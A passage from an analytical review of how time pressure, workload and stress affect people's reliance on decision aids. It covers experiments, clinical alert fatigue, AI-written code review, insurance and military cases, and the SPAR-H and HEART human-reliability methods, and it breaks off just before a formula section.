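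The researchers did not assign students to a high or low workload at a given moment, so something else may have both raised the workload ratings and caused the misses. Fatigue is a likely candidate because it rose and fell with workload, and students were 1.4 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict when their fatigue was a point higher than usual. The researchers put workload and fatigue into separate models, so the results can't show how much of the effect is due to each.

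The other weakness is that an earlier study by Griffiths and colleagues found no effect of workload when it tested 102 people with the same automation, which resolves conflicts by itself. Students in the newer study reported a higher workload, which may have made an effect easier to detect. Other findings also failed to repeat. In the earlier study, people who trusted the automation more than usual were slower to step in. In the newer study, such people were 1.36 times more likely to resolve a conflict that the automation missed, perhaps because they trusted it after learning when it would fail.

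### Stress under a judging audience

McGuire and Bernkopf (2023), in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions with Automation*, used the Trier Social Stress Test, a mock job interview, to induce stress. They randomly assigned participants to a stress condition and to a motivation condition, which offered money. Participants then learned patterns over many rounds with advice from two AI partners, one with high reliability and one with low reliability. The partner switched every ten rounds.

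Stress and money both affected how people relied on the highly reliable partner, and money had the stronger effect. Both had less effect, if any, on reliance on the unreliable partner. People took longer to reject advice than to accept it, especially from the reliable partner, and they took longest when they were both stressed and motivated. McGuire and Bernkopf think people deliberated more when they decided against the reliable partner.

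If stress affects the use of good advice more than bad, a reliability analysis that uses a single multiplier for stress will be wrong for at least one of the two aids, whichever way the effect goes. Stressed people with something to gain also took longer to reject advice. People under a deadline don't have that extra time, so the same person might reject good advice after thinking it over when stressed, but have to decide without thinking when hurried.

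The pattern-learning task differs greatly from jobs in which mistakes injure people, and the stress came from the interview, not from the task or the AI partner. A doctor whose patient is deteriorating feels stressed about the decision itself and may therefore examine the evidence more closely, whereas stress from an unrelated source is only a distraction.

In a drone experiment by Wohleber et al., people who reported high distress performed worse, but only under more demanding task conditions. How people felt on the day predicted their performance, but their lasting personality traits did not. Because the experiment measured distress without inducing it, distress could have caused the poor performance, or losing track of several drones could have caused the distress.

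### Pressure to perform

Pressure can also come from having something to lose. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes*, paid online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The workers gave an answer, saw an AI model's answer and could then change their own. Some received a fixed payment. Others started with a possible bonus and lost part of it for each mistake, 80 cents out of 2 dollars on half of the reviews and 10 cents out of 1 dollar on the other half. Nobody faced a time limit.

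The first version of the paper is subtitled "Performance Pressure Improves AI-Assisted Decision Making". In its main experiment, with 85 workers, those who risked losing 80 cents were significantly more likely than those on fixed pay to drop a wrong answer and follow correct advice, but they were no better at resisting wrong advice. Workers who risked losing 10 cents were significantly worse at resisting wrong advice than those on fixed pay.

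The effects were tiny. Haduong and Smith report an effect size of 0.023 for switching to correct advice, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that every worker under pressure did better than every worker on fixed pay. An effect that small could hardly be significant among 85 people, but the statistical test seems to have treated each worker's 16 judgements as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

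The experiment also could not have shown much change in overall accuracy. Haduong and Smith chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them, and the workers themselves were right 48 or 49 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Because the aid was exactly at the break-even reliability, following it more or less often would leave the number of errors about the same. With a good aid or a poor one, such a bonus might change total errors a good deal.

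A follow-up with 76 workers added explanations by highlighting words that had influenced the AI. Pressure no longer made workers significantly better at accepting right advice. Workers who risked losing 10 cents per mistake were again worse than those on fixed pay at resisting wrong advice. Haduong and Smith suspect that the highlighting was too persuasive.

The February 2025 version had more participants (302) and a weaker conclusion. Pressure from payment had small, mixed effects, but a time limit made people rely on the AI less appropriately. The comparison is useful because similar people did the same job under each kind of pressure.

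Neither version shows much about stress itself, since the workers might not have felt stressed about losing 80 cents. A bonus also gives people a reason to be careful, and these workers had unlimited time to do so. Extra pay reduced overreliance in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, as did extra pay combined with feedback in Shaw and Nave's study of chatbot users. Having something at stake can therefore frighten people, motivate them or do both, and the balance probably depends on the size of the stake and on whether they can affect the outcome.

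### Whether workload and stress act like deadlines

A queue acts most like a deadline, because both increase the penalty for time spent checking. A second task acts differently. When it does harm, it mostly makes people miss failures that the aid doesn't warn them about. Most of the deadline experiments could not have found this effect, because they showed people a recommendation on every trial and asked for a response. Some of the difference between the two sets of results may therefore come from the kind of aid rather than the kind of pressure. An experiment could test this by giving the same people the same unannounced failures, with a deadline on one day and a second task on another.

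Time pressure and multitasking also have different remedies. If the border officer has too few seconds for each traveller, adding seconds should help. If the officer is also watching a row of self-service machines, they may spend an extra ten seconds per traveller on the machines. Removing the machines, or giving the officer an alarm for the ones that need help, would help more.

The evidence on stress is too thin to give a multiplier, and it does not support using the multiplier for time pressure instead. HEART has separate multipliers for the two, and the one for emotional stress is much smaller than the one for a shortage of time. The experiments are consistent with separating them, but they do not show whether stress makes people accept more advice, or that its effect on the use of an aid is small.

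These conditions also overlap in real work, so it is easy to count the same effect twice. Suppose an officer has ten seconds for each traveller and needs six to compare the faces, but watching the machines takes five, which leaves the officer one second short. An analyst might multiply the error rate by 2 for high workload and by 2 again for time pressure, even though both multipliers account for the same missing second. The second multiplier would be justified only if watching the machines did some further harm, such as making the officer forget which face went with which passport.

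## What is known from workplaces

Experiments on time pressure and workload last minutes or hours, and nobody comes to harm if a participant accepts bad advice. Records from clinics, software companies, insurers and armies cover months or years of decisions with real consequences, but they are weaker evidence of the effects of time pressure. Nobody assigns the workload at random, so the busiest doctors may also have the sickest patients. Often nobody knows which recommendations were right, so it can be unclear whether staff who rarely overrule an aid are getting good advice or failing to check it.

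### Reminders and drug alerts in clinics

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of clinics in and around New York City between 2010 and mid-2013. The clinics' record system gave two kinds of alert. Reminders about recommended care, such as a vaccine or a cancer screening, usually appeared when the clinician opened a patient's record. Drug alerts warned of an allergy or a harmful interaction when the clinician wrote a prescription. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about 19 per cent of them. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1 per cent of the drug alerts.

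Each additional reminder clinicians received per visit was associated with a 30 per cent lower acceptance rate. In the laboratory, by contrast, hurried or busy people mostly accepted more advice or about the same amount.

A simple explanation is that clinicians have time for only a limited number of reminders. A clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20 per cent of them acts on 0.60 per visit. If a fourth reminder lowers the acceptance rate by 30 per cent, to 14 per cent, they act on 0.56 per visit, so the extra reminder takes up attention without leading to any more care.

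Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians who saw more patients or had more appointments in a year accepted about the same share of alerts as those with fewer. But annual totals are a poor measure of time pressure, since a part-time clinician with half as many patients may have just as little time for each one. The researchers had no data on time pressure, interruptions or multitasking, so they could not test whether hurried clinicians treat alerts differently.

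They also couldn't tell which dismissals were mistakes. A doctor may rightly dismiss a flu reminder because the patient has had the vaccine elsewhere. Repeated reminders make the acceptance rate harder to interpret, because one judgement about a patient could count as several dismissals. About a quarter of the reminders repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year, and clinicians who had dismissed the first dismissed later ones 88 per cent of the time.

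Ancker and colleagues cite a smaller study in which experts did judge whether dismissals were appropriate. The dismissed alerts warned about drugs that interact with the blood thinner warfarin. The only factor associated with inappropriate dismissals was the number of less important alerts that arrived at the same time. This is better evidence that a heavy load of alerts causes wrongful rejections, though it still comes from records, not an experiment.

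Hospital staff have similar trouble with alarms from wearable monitors. Of the 48 studies of these alerts in *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, 30 reported mainly negative effects and 14 positive ones. The alerts interrupted staff and added to their work more often than they gave clear instructions, and some staff came to ignore alarms or switch them off. In tests by Dixon and Wickens, drone pilots also acted on fewer alerts when many were false.

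### More code than reviewers can read

Software companies usually have a colleague review each code change before it goes into the product. If an AI model wrote the change, the reviewer decides whether to accept the model's work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double each engineer's output within a year. By April 2026, developers were submitting 44.3 changes a month on average, up from 21.2 before the announcement, and AI had written about 90 per cent of the changes.

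The number of reviewers grew much more slowly than the number of changes, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39 to 21 per cent. AI reviews rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

Developers nevertheless merged nearly the same share of changes into the product (91 per cent at first and 85 per cent later) and did not undo a larger share afterwards. Neither figure shows that reviewers stayed careful. The merge rate measures agreement, so it would also be high if reviewers approved changes without reading them. The rate of undone changes reflects a problem only if somebody notices it soon and removes the code rather than repairing it. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain.

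The revert rate can also stay flat while reviewers get much worse at catching defects, if the AI models improve at the same time. Suppose that 5 changes in 100 contain a serious defect and reviewers catch 60 per cent of them, so 2 reach customers. If better models reduce the defects to 3 in 100, but hurried reviewers catch only a third of them, 2 still reach customers.

Fewer comments don't prove that reviewers were careless. A reviewer can read a change closely and have nothing to add, and automated reviewers may have dealt with things that people used to point out. Late in the period, the company also began to approve some changes automatically, so its policy caused part of the fall in human review. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled, which is better evidence that people had reached a limit.

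Reviewers elsewhere also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines. In the 224 organisations covered by *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), the rate had fallen by June 2026 to 36 per cent of its early-2024 level for changes made with AI and to 46 per cent for other changes. Longer changes would lower this rate even if reviewers wrote as many comments as before. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most changes made by a human with AI help were closed by people without an explicit review.

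However, reviewers don't seem to trust code simply because an AI wrote it. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), changes from four of the five AI agents studied drew more comments on average than changes written by humans. A study by He and colleagues found about 9 per cent more comments on AI-written changes than on other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for the size of the change. Across the 224 organisations, scrutiny of code written without AI also fell. These results fit a shortage of time for all reviews better than a special trust in AI.

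### Advice that replaces work and advice that adds work

The clinicians in New York and the code reviewers both seem to have given proper attention to a roughly fixed number of items. The clinicians dismissed the rest and the reviewers approved the rest, which in each case was the quicker response. Dismissing a reminder takes a click, while accepting it means ordering a test or talking to the patient about a vaccine. Approving a code change also takes a click, while rejecting it means finding a fault and explaining it.

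A heavier load should therefore make people accept more advice that saves them work, such as a finished answer, and dismiss more advice that adds work, such as an alert that interrupts them. Most laboratory aids offer answers that people can adopt at once, as in the experiment by Snyder and colleagues, where one click selected the algorithm's suggestion. That may be why laboratory and clinical findings differ.

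| Advice | Quickest response | Mistake to expect under load |
|---|---|---|
| A reminder that a patient needs a test | Dismiss it | Wrongful rejection |
| A code change awaiting approval | Approve it | Overreliance |
| A claim marked for denial | Sign the denial | Overreliance |
| No alert about a prescription | Carry on | Overreliance |

Prescribing software adds work when it shows an alert and saves work when it doesn't. A busy doctor may therefore dismiss the alerts and still assume that a prescription without one is safe.

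In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, hospital staff similarly said they quickly dismissed alerts that came at a bad moment, such as when they opened a patient's chart for another purpose, but valued alerts that saved them effort. One wanted a single message saying that all of a patient's blood tests were back, because doctors spend much of the day keeping track of them.

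This distinction is inferred from different jobs, and the quality of the advice may explain part of the contrast. Clinicians may have dismissed reminders because so many were repeats or irrelevant, and reviewers may have approved code because it was mostly good. A clinic could test the distinction by attaching a ready-made order to some reminders, so that clinicians could accept them with one click. If response speed matters, busy clinicians should accept more of those reminders than less busy ones do.

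### Insurance denials signed in batches

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had denied over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An algorithm picked out claims in which the test or treatment did not match the diagnosis. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, according to internal documents and former employees. One former doctor said signing 50 took ten seconds.

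Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. Two members have since sued the company in California over the system, according to The Hospitalist.

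One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. At five minutes per file, this would have taken about 10,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for about 30 doctors. Alan Muney, who led the development of the system, said that manual reviews would have meant hiring many more doctors. The company also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many cases they had cleared.

The doctors had far too little time if their task was to examine each claim, but enough if it was only to sign a list. The company designed the process around a signature, so the 1.2 seconds are not evidence that time pressure made the doctors skip checks they would otherwise have done. They might have opened no more files even with an hour per batch.

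The reports also do not establish how many of the denials were wrong. One patient, a doctor, contested the denial of a 350-dollar blood test, and an independent reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test. But Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal. If wrongly denied patients are no more likely to appeal than others, appeals can expose at most one wrong denial in 20.

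### Military targets

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that the Israeli army had used an AI-based system called Lavender to identify people in Gaza as targets for assassination (Fortune, 2024). A source said they would spend about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male (excerpted in Longreads, 2024). According to the same account, the army let officers adopt the system's lists early in the war without requiring them to look at the underlying intelligence.

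The army denied this on the day of publication, saying that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives, according to The Washington Times (2024). *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully assess the claims without access to the army's systems.

If the sources were right, lack of time was only part of the problem. According to Ynetnews, they described constant pressure to supply more targets and said that the army had approved the system after a random sample showed it to be 90 per cent accurate. About one person in ten on the lists would then have been there by mistake. Checking only the person's sex would catch few of those mistakes however long it took, so time spent per case is a poor measure of checking unless one also knows what the reviewer looked at.

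An internal Pentagon inquiry into an American strike cites a shortage of time, though its findings are so far public only through press reports. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* summarises a Bloomberg report on the inquiry. Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming first assault had shortened the time available to finalise targets. They also said that some staff relied too heavily on AI, especially the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for planning military strikes. Those staff had expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence.

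The mistake was in the main targeting database, which still listed the school as a military site. The land had once belonged to a military compound. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that satellite images showed walls, separate entrances and a playground, and that an analyst had noticed some of the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not linked to that database. It adds that the reporting does not establish that an AI system chose the target. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

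On this account, staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound, the omission error Mosier and colleagues described. Someone with more time might have looked at the recent images and seen the playground. But the officials also blamed cuts to the staff who work on protecting civilians, and the old imagery would also have misled a planner who was not rushed.

In mid-October 2026 the Pentagon said the investigation was ongoing, while officials told Bloomberg the report had been nearly complete for months, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Even the full report may not settle how much the shortage of time mattered. To estimate a multiplier, an analyst would need to know how often planners miss such errors with and without enough time, and an inquiry into a single strike can't provide either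 rate.

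## How SPAR-H and HEART count time and stress

Engineers who need a multiplier for time or stress usually take one from a published method such as SPAR-H or HEART. Neither was designed for decision aids, but an analyst can use either to estimate how often a hurried border officer would let an impostor through.

### A SPAR-H estimate, step by step

*The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* (Gertman, Blackman and colleagues, 2005) sets out the method and provides worksheets for analysts. The analyst first decides whether the task a person might fail at is an action, a diagnosis or both. An *action* is a simple physical step, such as pressing a button or turning a dial, and has a base error rate of 0.001. A *diagnosis* includes all the thinking involved, from working out what is wrong with a reactor to deciding to act, and has a base error rate of 0.01. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley,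 Kelly and colleagues, 2011) tells analysts to include both unless they can justify leaving one out. Under ordinary conditions, the two together give an error probability of about 0.011.

An officer who decides whether to accept a face recognition result is making a diagnosis in this sense, and so is one who accepts it without looking at the traveller, which means that both start from the same error probability of 0.01.

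The analyst then rates eight performance shaping factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics (including displays and software), fitness for duty, and work processes. Each factor has a normal level, called nominal, with a multiplier of 1. Whaley and colleagues tell analysts to leave a factor at nominal unless it significantly affects the chance of failure.

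The table gives the time and stress levels for diagnosis. The time levels come from the 2005 manual, as reported by Laumann and Rasmussen (2014) in *Suggestions for improvements to the definitions of SPAR-H performance shaping factors*. The stress multipliers also appear in an older worksheet from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

| Factor | Level | Meaning | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
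| Available time | Inadequate | The person cannot finish the diagnosis in time | Failure is certain |
| Available time | Barely adequate | Two-thirds of the average time needed | 10 |
| Available time | Nominal | Enough time, on average | 1 |
| Available time | Extra | One to two times the nominal time, and more than 30 minutes | 0.1 |
| Available time | Expansive | More than twice the nominal time, and more than 30 minutes | 0.01 |
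| Stress | Extreme | Most people's performance gets drastically worse | 5 |
| Stress | High | Above the level that suits good performance, for instance because of unexpected alarms | 2 |
| Stress | Nominal | A level that helps performance or makes little difference | 1 |

If an officer needs six seconds on average to compare two faces, four seconds is barely adequate time. The older worksheet defined barely adequate time as less than 20 minutes, which would have put every border officer at that level. But the credit for extra time still starts at 30 minutes, so an officer with a minute for a six-second comparison gets the same multiplier as one with seven seconds.

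When a task includes both a diagnosis and an action, Whaley and colleagues also tell the analyst to give the action the time it normally needs and leave the rest for the diagnosis. If an officer has seven seconds and needs three to record the entry, four are left for judging the faces. Any shortage of time therefore shortens the diagnosis, which is also where a hurried officer would probably save time.

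For an officer with barely adequate time and high stress, the estimate for the diagnosis is 0.01 × 10 × 2 = 0.2. Suppose the display is also misleading, which has a multiplier of 50. The product is then 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, which is impossible as a probability. SPAR-H has a correction for such cases:

error probability = (N × F) / (N × (F − 1) + 1)

where N is the base rate and F the product of all the multipliers. Here that gives 10 / (0.01 × 999 + 1) = 10 / 10.99, or 0.91.

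The formula amounts to multiplying the odds of failure rather than the probability. A base rate of 0.01 means one failure for every 99 successes. Multiplying the failures by 1,000 gives 1,000 failures for every 99 successes, so the probability of failure becomes 1,000 out of 1,099, or about 0.91.

The documents disagree about when to apply the correction formula. The 2005 manual applies it whenever three or more factors are harmful, whereas Whaley and colleagues apply it only when the plain product would exceed 1. The difference is small for high stress (2), moderate complexity (2) and a poor procedure (5), which give 0.2 without the correction and 0.17 with it. It matters more with two severe factors. Barely adequate time and a misleading display give a product of 5, which the 2005 rule leaves uncorrected because only two factors are harmful, while the later rule reduces it to 0.83.

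Whaley and colleagues also suggest a lower limit of 0.00001 on the estimated probability of any single human error. They point out that men in their forties die of heart attacks at a rate of about one in a million per hour, so at probabilities below that limit an analyst would have to count the chance that the operator collapses.

### Where the multiplier of 10 comes from

*The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) links the time multipliers to THERP, an older method for nuclear plants that Swain and Guttmann published as a handbook in 1983. THERP estimates the chance that a control room crew fails to diagnose an abnormal event within a given time after the alarm. That chance is 0.5 at ten minutes and 0.1 at twenty. The twenty-minute figure is ten times the SPAR-H base rate for diagnosis, which gives the multiplier of 10.

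Laumann and Rasmussen ask why SPAR-H left out the figure for ten minutes, which would give a multiplier of 50. They think that figure fits "barely adequate" better. For the petroleum industry, they provisionally propose multipliers of 50 for extreme time pressure and 10 for high or moderate time pressure. They would also drop the 0.01 multiplier for expansive time, which they consider very optimistic.

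The THERP figures are for a crew that may run out of time before finding an explanation. An officer with a decision aid has an answer from the start, and the main danger is accepting a wrong one. More time helps in both cases, but there is no reason to expect it to help equally.

The experiments on decision aids found much smaller effects than a factor of 10. In luggage screening, halving the time limit raised the total error rate by a factor of 1.7, and the factors for face matching, pathology and the alien puzzles were all below 1.5. Part of the gap arises because participants already made many errors, and a rate of 20 per cent cannot rise tenfold. But even the odds of an error, which have no upper limit, rose only by a factor of about 1.8 in luggage screening. Many of the deadlines were also fairly mild, and most participants were novices. The error rates of trained operators who rarely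 fail might rise by a larger factor under time pressure, as the calculations from the air traffic control experiment suggest.

### Counting the same shortage twice

SPAR-H's broad definition of stress includes excessive workload, heat, noise and poor ventilation. Whaley and colleagues also count the *feeling* of being short of time as stress, and use the available time factor only to compare the time available with the time required. Laumann and Rasmussen found that another SPAR-H guideline counts perceived time pressure under available time, so analysts who follow different documents could reasonably rate the same situation differently.

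For the officer with four seconds per traveller, the time shortage gives an estimate of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. If the analyst then assumes that anyone so hurried must be under high stress, the estimate doubles to 0.2, although the situation is the same. To avoid this, Whaley and colleagues tell analysts to minimise the effect of time on the stress rating once they have counted it under available time. A separate source of stress, such as a passenger who threatens the officer, would still justify the extra factor of 2.

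Analysts don't seem to keep time and stress apart in practice. Laumann and Rasmussen cite an analysis by Ronald Boring in which analysts' ratings of the two factors correlated at 0.67 for diagnoses and 0.50 for actions. They suggest that the overlapping definitions could be the reason. But accidents that leave little time are often frightening too, so the ratings would correlate somewhat even if every analyst rated both factors perfectly.

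Laumann and Rasmussen would solve the problem by limiting the stress factor to *threat stress*, the fear of physical or psychological harm. They argue that nearly everything else under stress, including time pressure, already belongs to another factor. Their highest level, which assumes certain failure, would apply to operators whose lives are in immediate danger, such as in a burning control room. A moderate level would apply to operators who fear that a mistake will damage their self-esteem or professional status, which is close to the fear that the Trier Social Stress Test induces. Whaley and colleagues list the same fear under extreme stress, so an analyst would give it the highest multiplier under the current guidance and one of the lower ones under the proposal.

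Laumann and Rasmussen did not propose numbers for the lower levels of threat stress. For ethical reasons, researchers can hardly make people fear for their lives in order to measure how often they make mistakes.

Workload is harder to place than time, because SPAR-H has no separate factor for it. If an officer also has to watch a row of self-service machines, an analyst could count this as excessive workload, which belongs under stress, or as several things to diagnose at once, which belongs under complexity. An analyst who chooses both high stress and moderate complexity multiplies the base rate by 4 for one additional task. Distraction also appears under fitness for duty, although Whaley and colleagues mainly mean distraction by personal problems and bad news.

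Whaley and colleagues reserve the higher stress levels for situations outside what operators have experienced or trained for, and tell analysts to rate an expected situation as nominal even if it makes people somewhat anxious. Analysts would therefore apply no stress multiplier for long queues that officers face every summer, but might still apply the multiplier of 10 for barely adequate time.

All of this assumes that the factors are independent. Baweja, Coles and colleagues (2023) reviewed several methods in *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors*, written for the NRC, which was examining the formula in its newer method, IDHEAS-ECA. They quote a statement in the 2005 SPAR-H manual that "dependence is unknown" when analysts consider so many factors together. They also interviewed eight people who had developed or studied such methods.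 All but one of the developers thought that the factors probably depend on one another, although most of the methods treat them as independent. Most of the developers' formulas multiply the factors, and the developers generally attributed their formulas to historical convention.

### HEART and its assessed proportions

Jerry Williams proposed HEART in 1985 as a method for any industry. *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) describes uses in healthcare, rail, aviation and offshore engineering. The analyst chooses one of nine generic tasks, each with its own base error rate, and then identifies which of 38 error-producing conditions apply.

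A HEART multiplier is the most that a condition could be expected to change the error rate. The analyst judges how much of that maximum applies, as a proportion between 0 and 1, and calculates

error probability = G × [(M₁ − 1) × A₁ + 1] × [(M₂ − 1) × A₂ + 1] × …

where G is the base rate of the generic task, M the maximum multiplier for each condition and A its assessed proportion. If A is 0, the condition has no effect, and if A is 1, it has its full effect.

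In HEART, shortage of time can multiply the probability of error by up to 11. If an analyst treats passport control as a routine, highly practised, rapid task that needs little skill, the base rate is 0.02. If shortage of time has 40 per cent of its maximum effect, the multiplier is (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5, and the estimated probability of error is 0.1. Emotional stress at half its maximum effect raises this to 0.115 with the original maximum multiplier of 1.3, or to 0.15 with the revised maximum of 2.

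In HEART, the assessed proportion often matters more than the maximum. An analyst would have to choose a proportion of 0.07 for shortage of time to match the factor of 1.7 found in luggage screening, and 0.16 to match the factor of 2.6 for missed weapons. An analyst who felt that time was "moderately" short and chose 0.5 would use a multiplier of 6. HEART can fit the experiments, but only if the analyst already knows roughly what they found.

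In HEART, a shortage of time cannot reduce the error rate, whatever proportion the analyst chooses, because the lowest possible multiplier is 1. In the simplified example, the officer's errors fell from 20 to 8 when a long queue stopped the checking, which would require a multiplier of 0.4 and a proportion of −0.06. SPAR-H has the same limitation, since its time multiplier falls below 1 only when people have more time than they need.

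Analysts can count time twice in HEART too. One of its generic tasks is a fairly simple task that people perform rapidly or give scant attention, with a base rate of 0.09. An analyst who picks it because the officer is hurrying, and then applies the full multiplier for shortage of time, gets an error probability of 0.99.

### How good the evidence for HEART's numbers is

Bell and Williams looked through about 25,000 papers and abstracts to update the list of conditions. They kept only the 180 papers that reported usable error data, had at least ten people in each condition and used participants representative of the working population. For each condition on the list, they looked at how the results clustered and used expert judgement to estimate the worst case.

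Bell and Williams kept 32 of HEART's 38 original conditions, either because new evidence supported them or because no new evidence challenged them. A condition may therefore remain unchanged without having been tested again. Bell and Williams report that time pressure multiplies errors by about 11 and boredom by about 1.4.

The revised figure for stress rests on little evidence. Bell and Williams raised the maximum from 1.3 to 2 based on a few studies, whose ratios ranged from 1.02 to 2.2. The 2.2 ratio compares more anxious people with less anxious ones, who may differ in other ways, so it does not show what happens when the same person becomes stressed. Bell and Williams call 2 a prudent choice until better evidence appears, and say qualitative research might justify a higher figure.

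They also added distraction and interruption as a condition, with a maximum multiplier of 4. This condition matches the effect of a second task more closely than anything in SPAR-H. But the multiplier comes from studies of errors in general. In the electronic prescribing experiment, interruptions did not change how often people followed the software's mistakes, so an analyst can't assume that a multiplier for distraction also describes overreliance.

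### A generic task in which the advice is always right

HEART's most reliable generic task is the closest to working with a decision aid. The task is to respond correctly to a system command with the help of an automated system that accurately interprets what is happening. Its base error rate is 0.00002, or one in 50,000. Whaley and colleagues expect typical errors by control room crews after something has gone wrong to have probabilities between 0.1 and 0.0001, so even the lower end of their range is five times HEART's rate.

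The full multiplier for shortage of time raises the estimate to 0.00002 × 11 = 0.00022. Also applying the maximum multipliers for stress (2) and distraction (4) raises it to only 0.00176, less than two errors in 1,000.

These figures are low because the task description assumes that the automated system is accurate. Suppose an analyst uses them for a face recognition system that is wrong for 8 travellers in 100. An officer who accepts every result makes 80 errors in 1,000, about 45 times as many as the estimate with all three conditions at their maximum. The estimate might be reasonable for the 92 travellers the system gets right, but it does not cover the other eight, for whom a correct response means overruling the system.

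An analyst could choose a different generic task and treat the officer as doing the comparison unaided, with a base rate of 0.02 or 0.09, but the estimate would then leave out the effect of the system's advice.

### Where an analyst could enter the quality of the advice

SPAR-H has two obvious places to count a wrong answer from a decision aid, the display and the procedure. Its ergonomics factor covers computer software and has four levels, with multipliers of 0.5 for good, 1 for nominal, 10 for poor and 50 for missing or misleading. *The Suitability of the SPAR-H "Ergonomics/HMI" PSF in a Computerized Control Room* (Rasmussen and Laumann, 2014) discusses these levels in detail. The wrong answer could count as a misleading display. It could also count as a procedure that directs people to do the wrong thing, which Whaley and colleagues tell analysts to rate as "available, but poor", a level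 with a multiplier of only 5.

| How the analyst enters the aid | Enough time | Barely adequate time, or a full shortage in HEART |
|---|---|---|
| SPAR-H, good display | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| SPAR-H, nominal display and procedure | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| SPAR-H, procedure that directs improper actions | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| SPAR-H, misleading display | 0.5 | 5, corrected to 0.83 |
| HEART, response with an accurate automated system | 0.00002 | 0.00022 |

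The estimate for the same wrong recommendation is 0.05 if the analyst treats it as a procedure and 0.5 if they treat it as a display. Under the procedure factor, having no procedure (50) counts as ten times worse than having one that directs improper actions (5). But the prescribing experiment showed that wrong advice from a decision aid can be worse than no advice.

The multiplier of 50 for a misleading display has little to do with recommendations either. Rasmussen and Laumann trace it to a THERP figure of 0.05 for mistakes with manual controls whose design goes against what most people strongly expect. A wrong "same person" result does not surprise the officer in this way, and may look exactly like a correct one.

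An aid that is usually right also fits none of the levels. Rasmussen and Laumann interviewed five analysts who used such methods, and one described a similar difficulty with a control room. Its displays were good in general but unclear about one thing that mattered in the scenario, and the analyst had to choose between "good" and "poor". A face recognition system that is right for 92 travellers in 100 is a good display for most of them but misleading for the other eight, so any level the analyst chooses will be wrong for some travellers.

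In every row but one, less time multiplies the estimate by 10 in SPAR-H and by 11 in HEART. The quality of the advice changes the starting rate but not the time multiplier. The SPAR-H estimate for a hurried officer with an excellent aid is therefore ten times that for an unhurried officer with the same aid, although the aid may keep the hurried officer's errors low.

The exception is the misleading display, where the estimate rises only from 0.5 to 0.83 because a probability can't exceed 1. On the odds scale, which the correction uses, the time factor is still 10. The correction also makes a shortage of time look proportionally less harmful when the display is misleading than when it is good. When a queue makes an officer stop comparing faces, the shortage is proportionally more harmful if the display is misleading.

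Some of HEART's error producing conditions also concern the quality of information. One is unreliable instrumentation, which has a maximum multiplier of 1.6. It applies when the instruments are unreliable enough for people to notice, but people who overrely on an aid often haven't noticed that it is unreliable. Like the other conditions, it would multiply whatever the analyst had entered for time.

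### The person as a second checker

After applying the multipliers, a SPAR-H analyst considers *dependence*, which means that one failure changes the chance of another. This step comes closer to overreliance. Whaley and colleagues explain that dependence usually arises when people keep a mistaken picture of the situation. In their example, a second checker who stands over the shoulder of the person doing the work is likely to miss that person's errors if the two know and trust each other and the check involves no form.

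Dependence has five levels, from zero to complete. At the high level, SPAR-H replaces an error probability P with (1 + P) / 2, so a checker who would normally fail once in 100 times fails about half the time after the first person has failed. An officer who trusts the face recognition system is in much the same position as that checker. Whaley and colleagues include time demand, workload and misleading feedback among the reasons for dependence.

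However, they intend this step for links between human errors, and the rule about second checkers applies to only a few situations. They could not think of a case in the NRC's standard plant models in which the second failure in a sequence was a failure to check the first. An analyst who used the step for a decision aid anyway would have to choose the level by judgement, since nobody derived the levels from experiments with such aids. If the analyst had already multiplied the officer's error rate by 10 for barely adequate time, raising the level because of a long queue would count the queue twice.

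## A calculation in which the effect of time depends on whether the advice is right

SPAR-H and HEART multiply an officer's error rate by 10 and 11 respectively when time is severely short, whether the face recognition system is excellent or poor. A short calculation shows what the multiplier would have to be if hurried people check less.

### The formula

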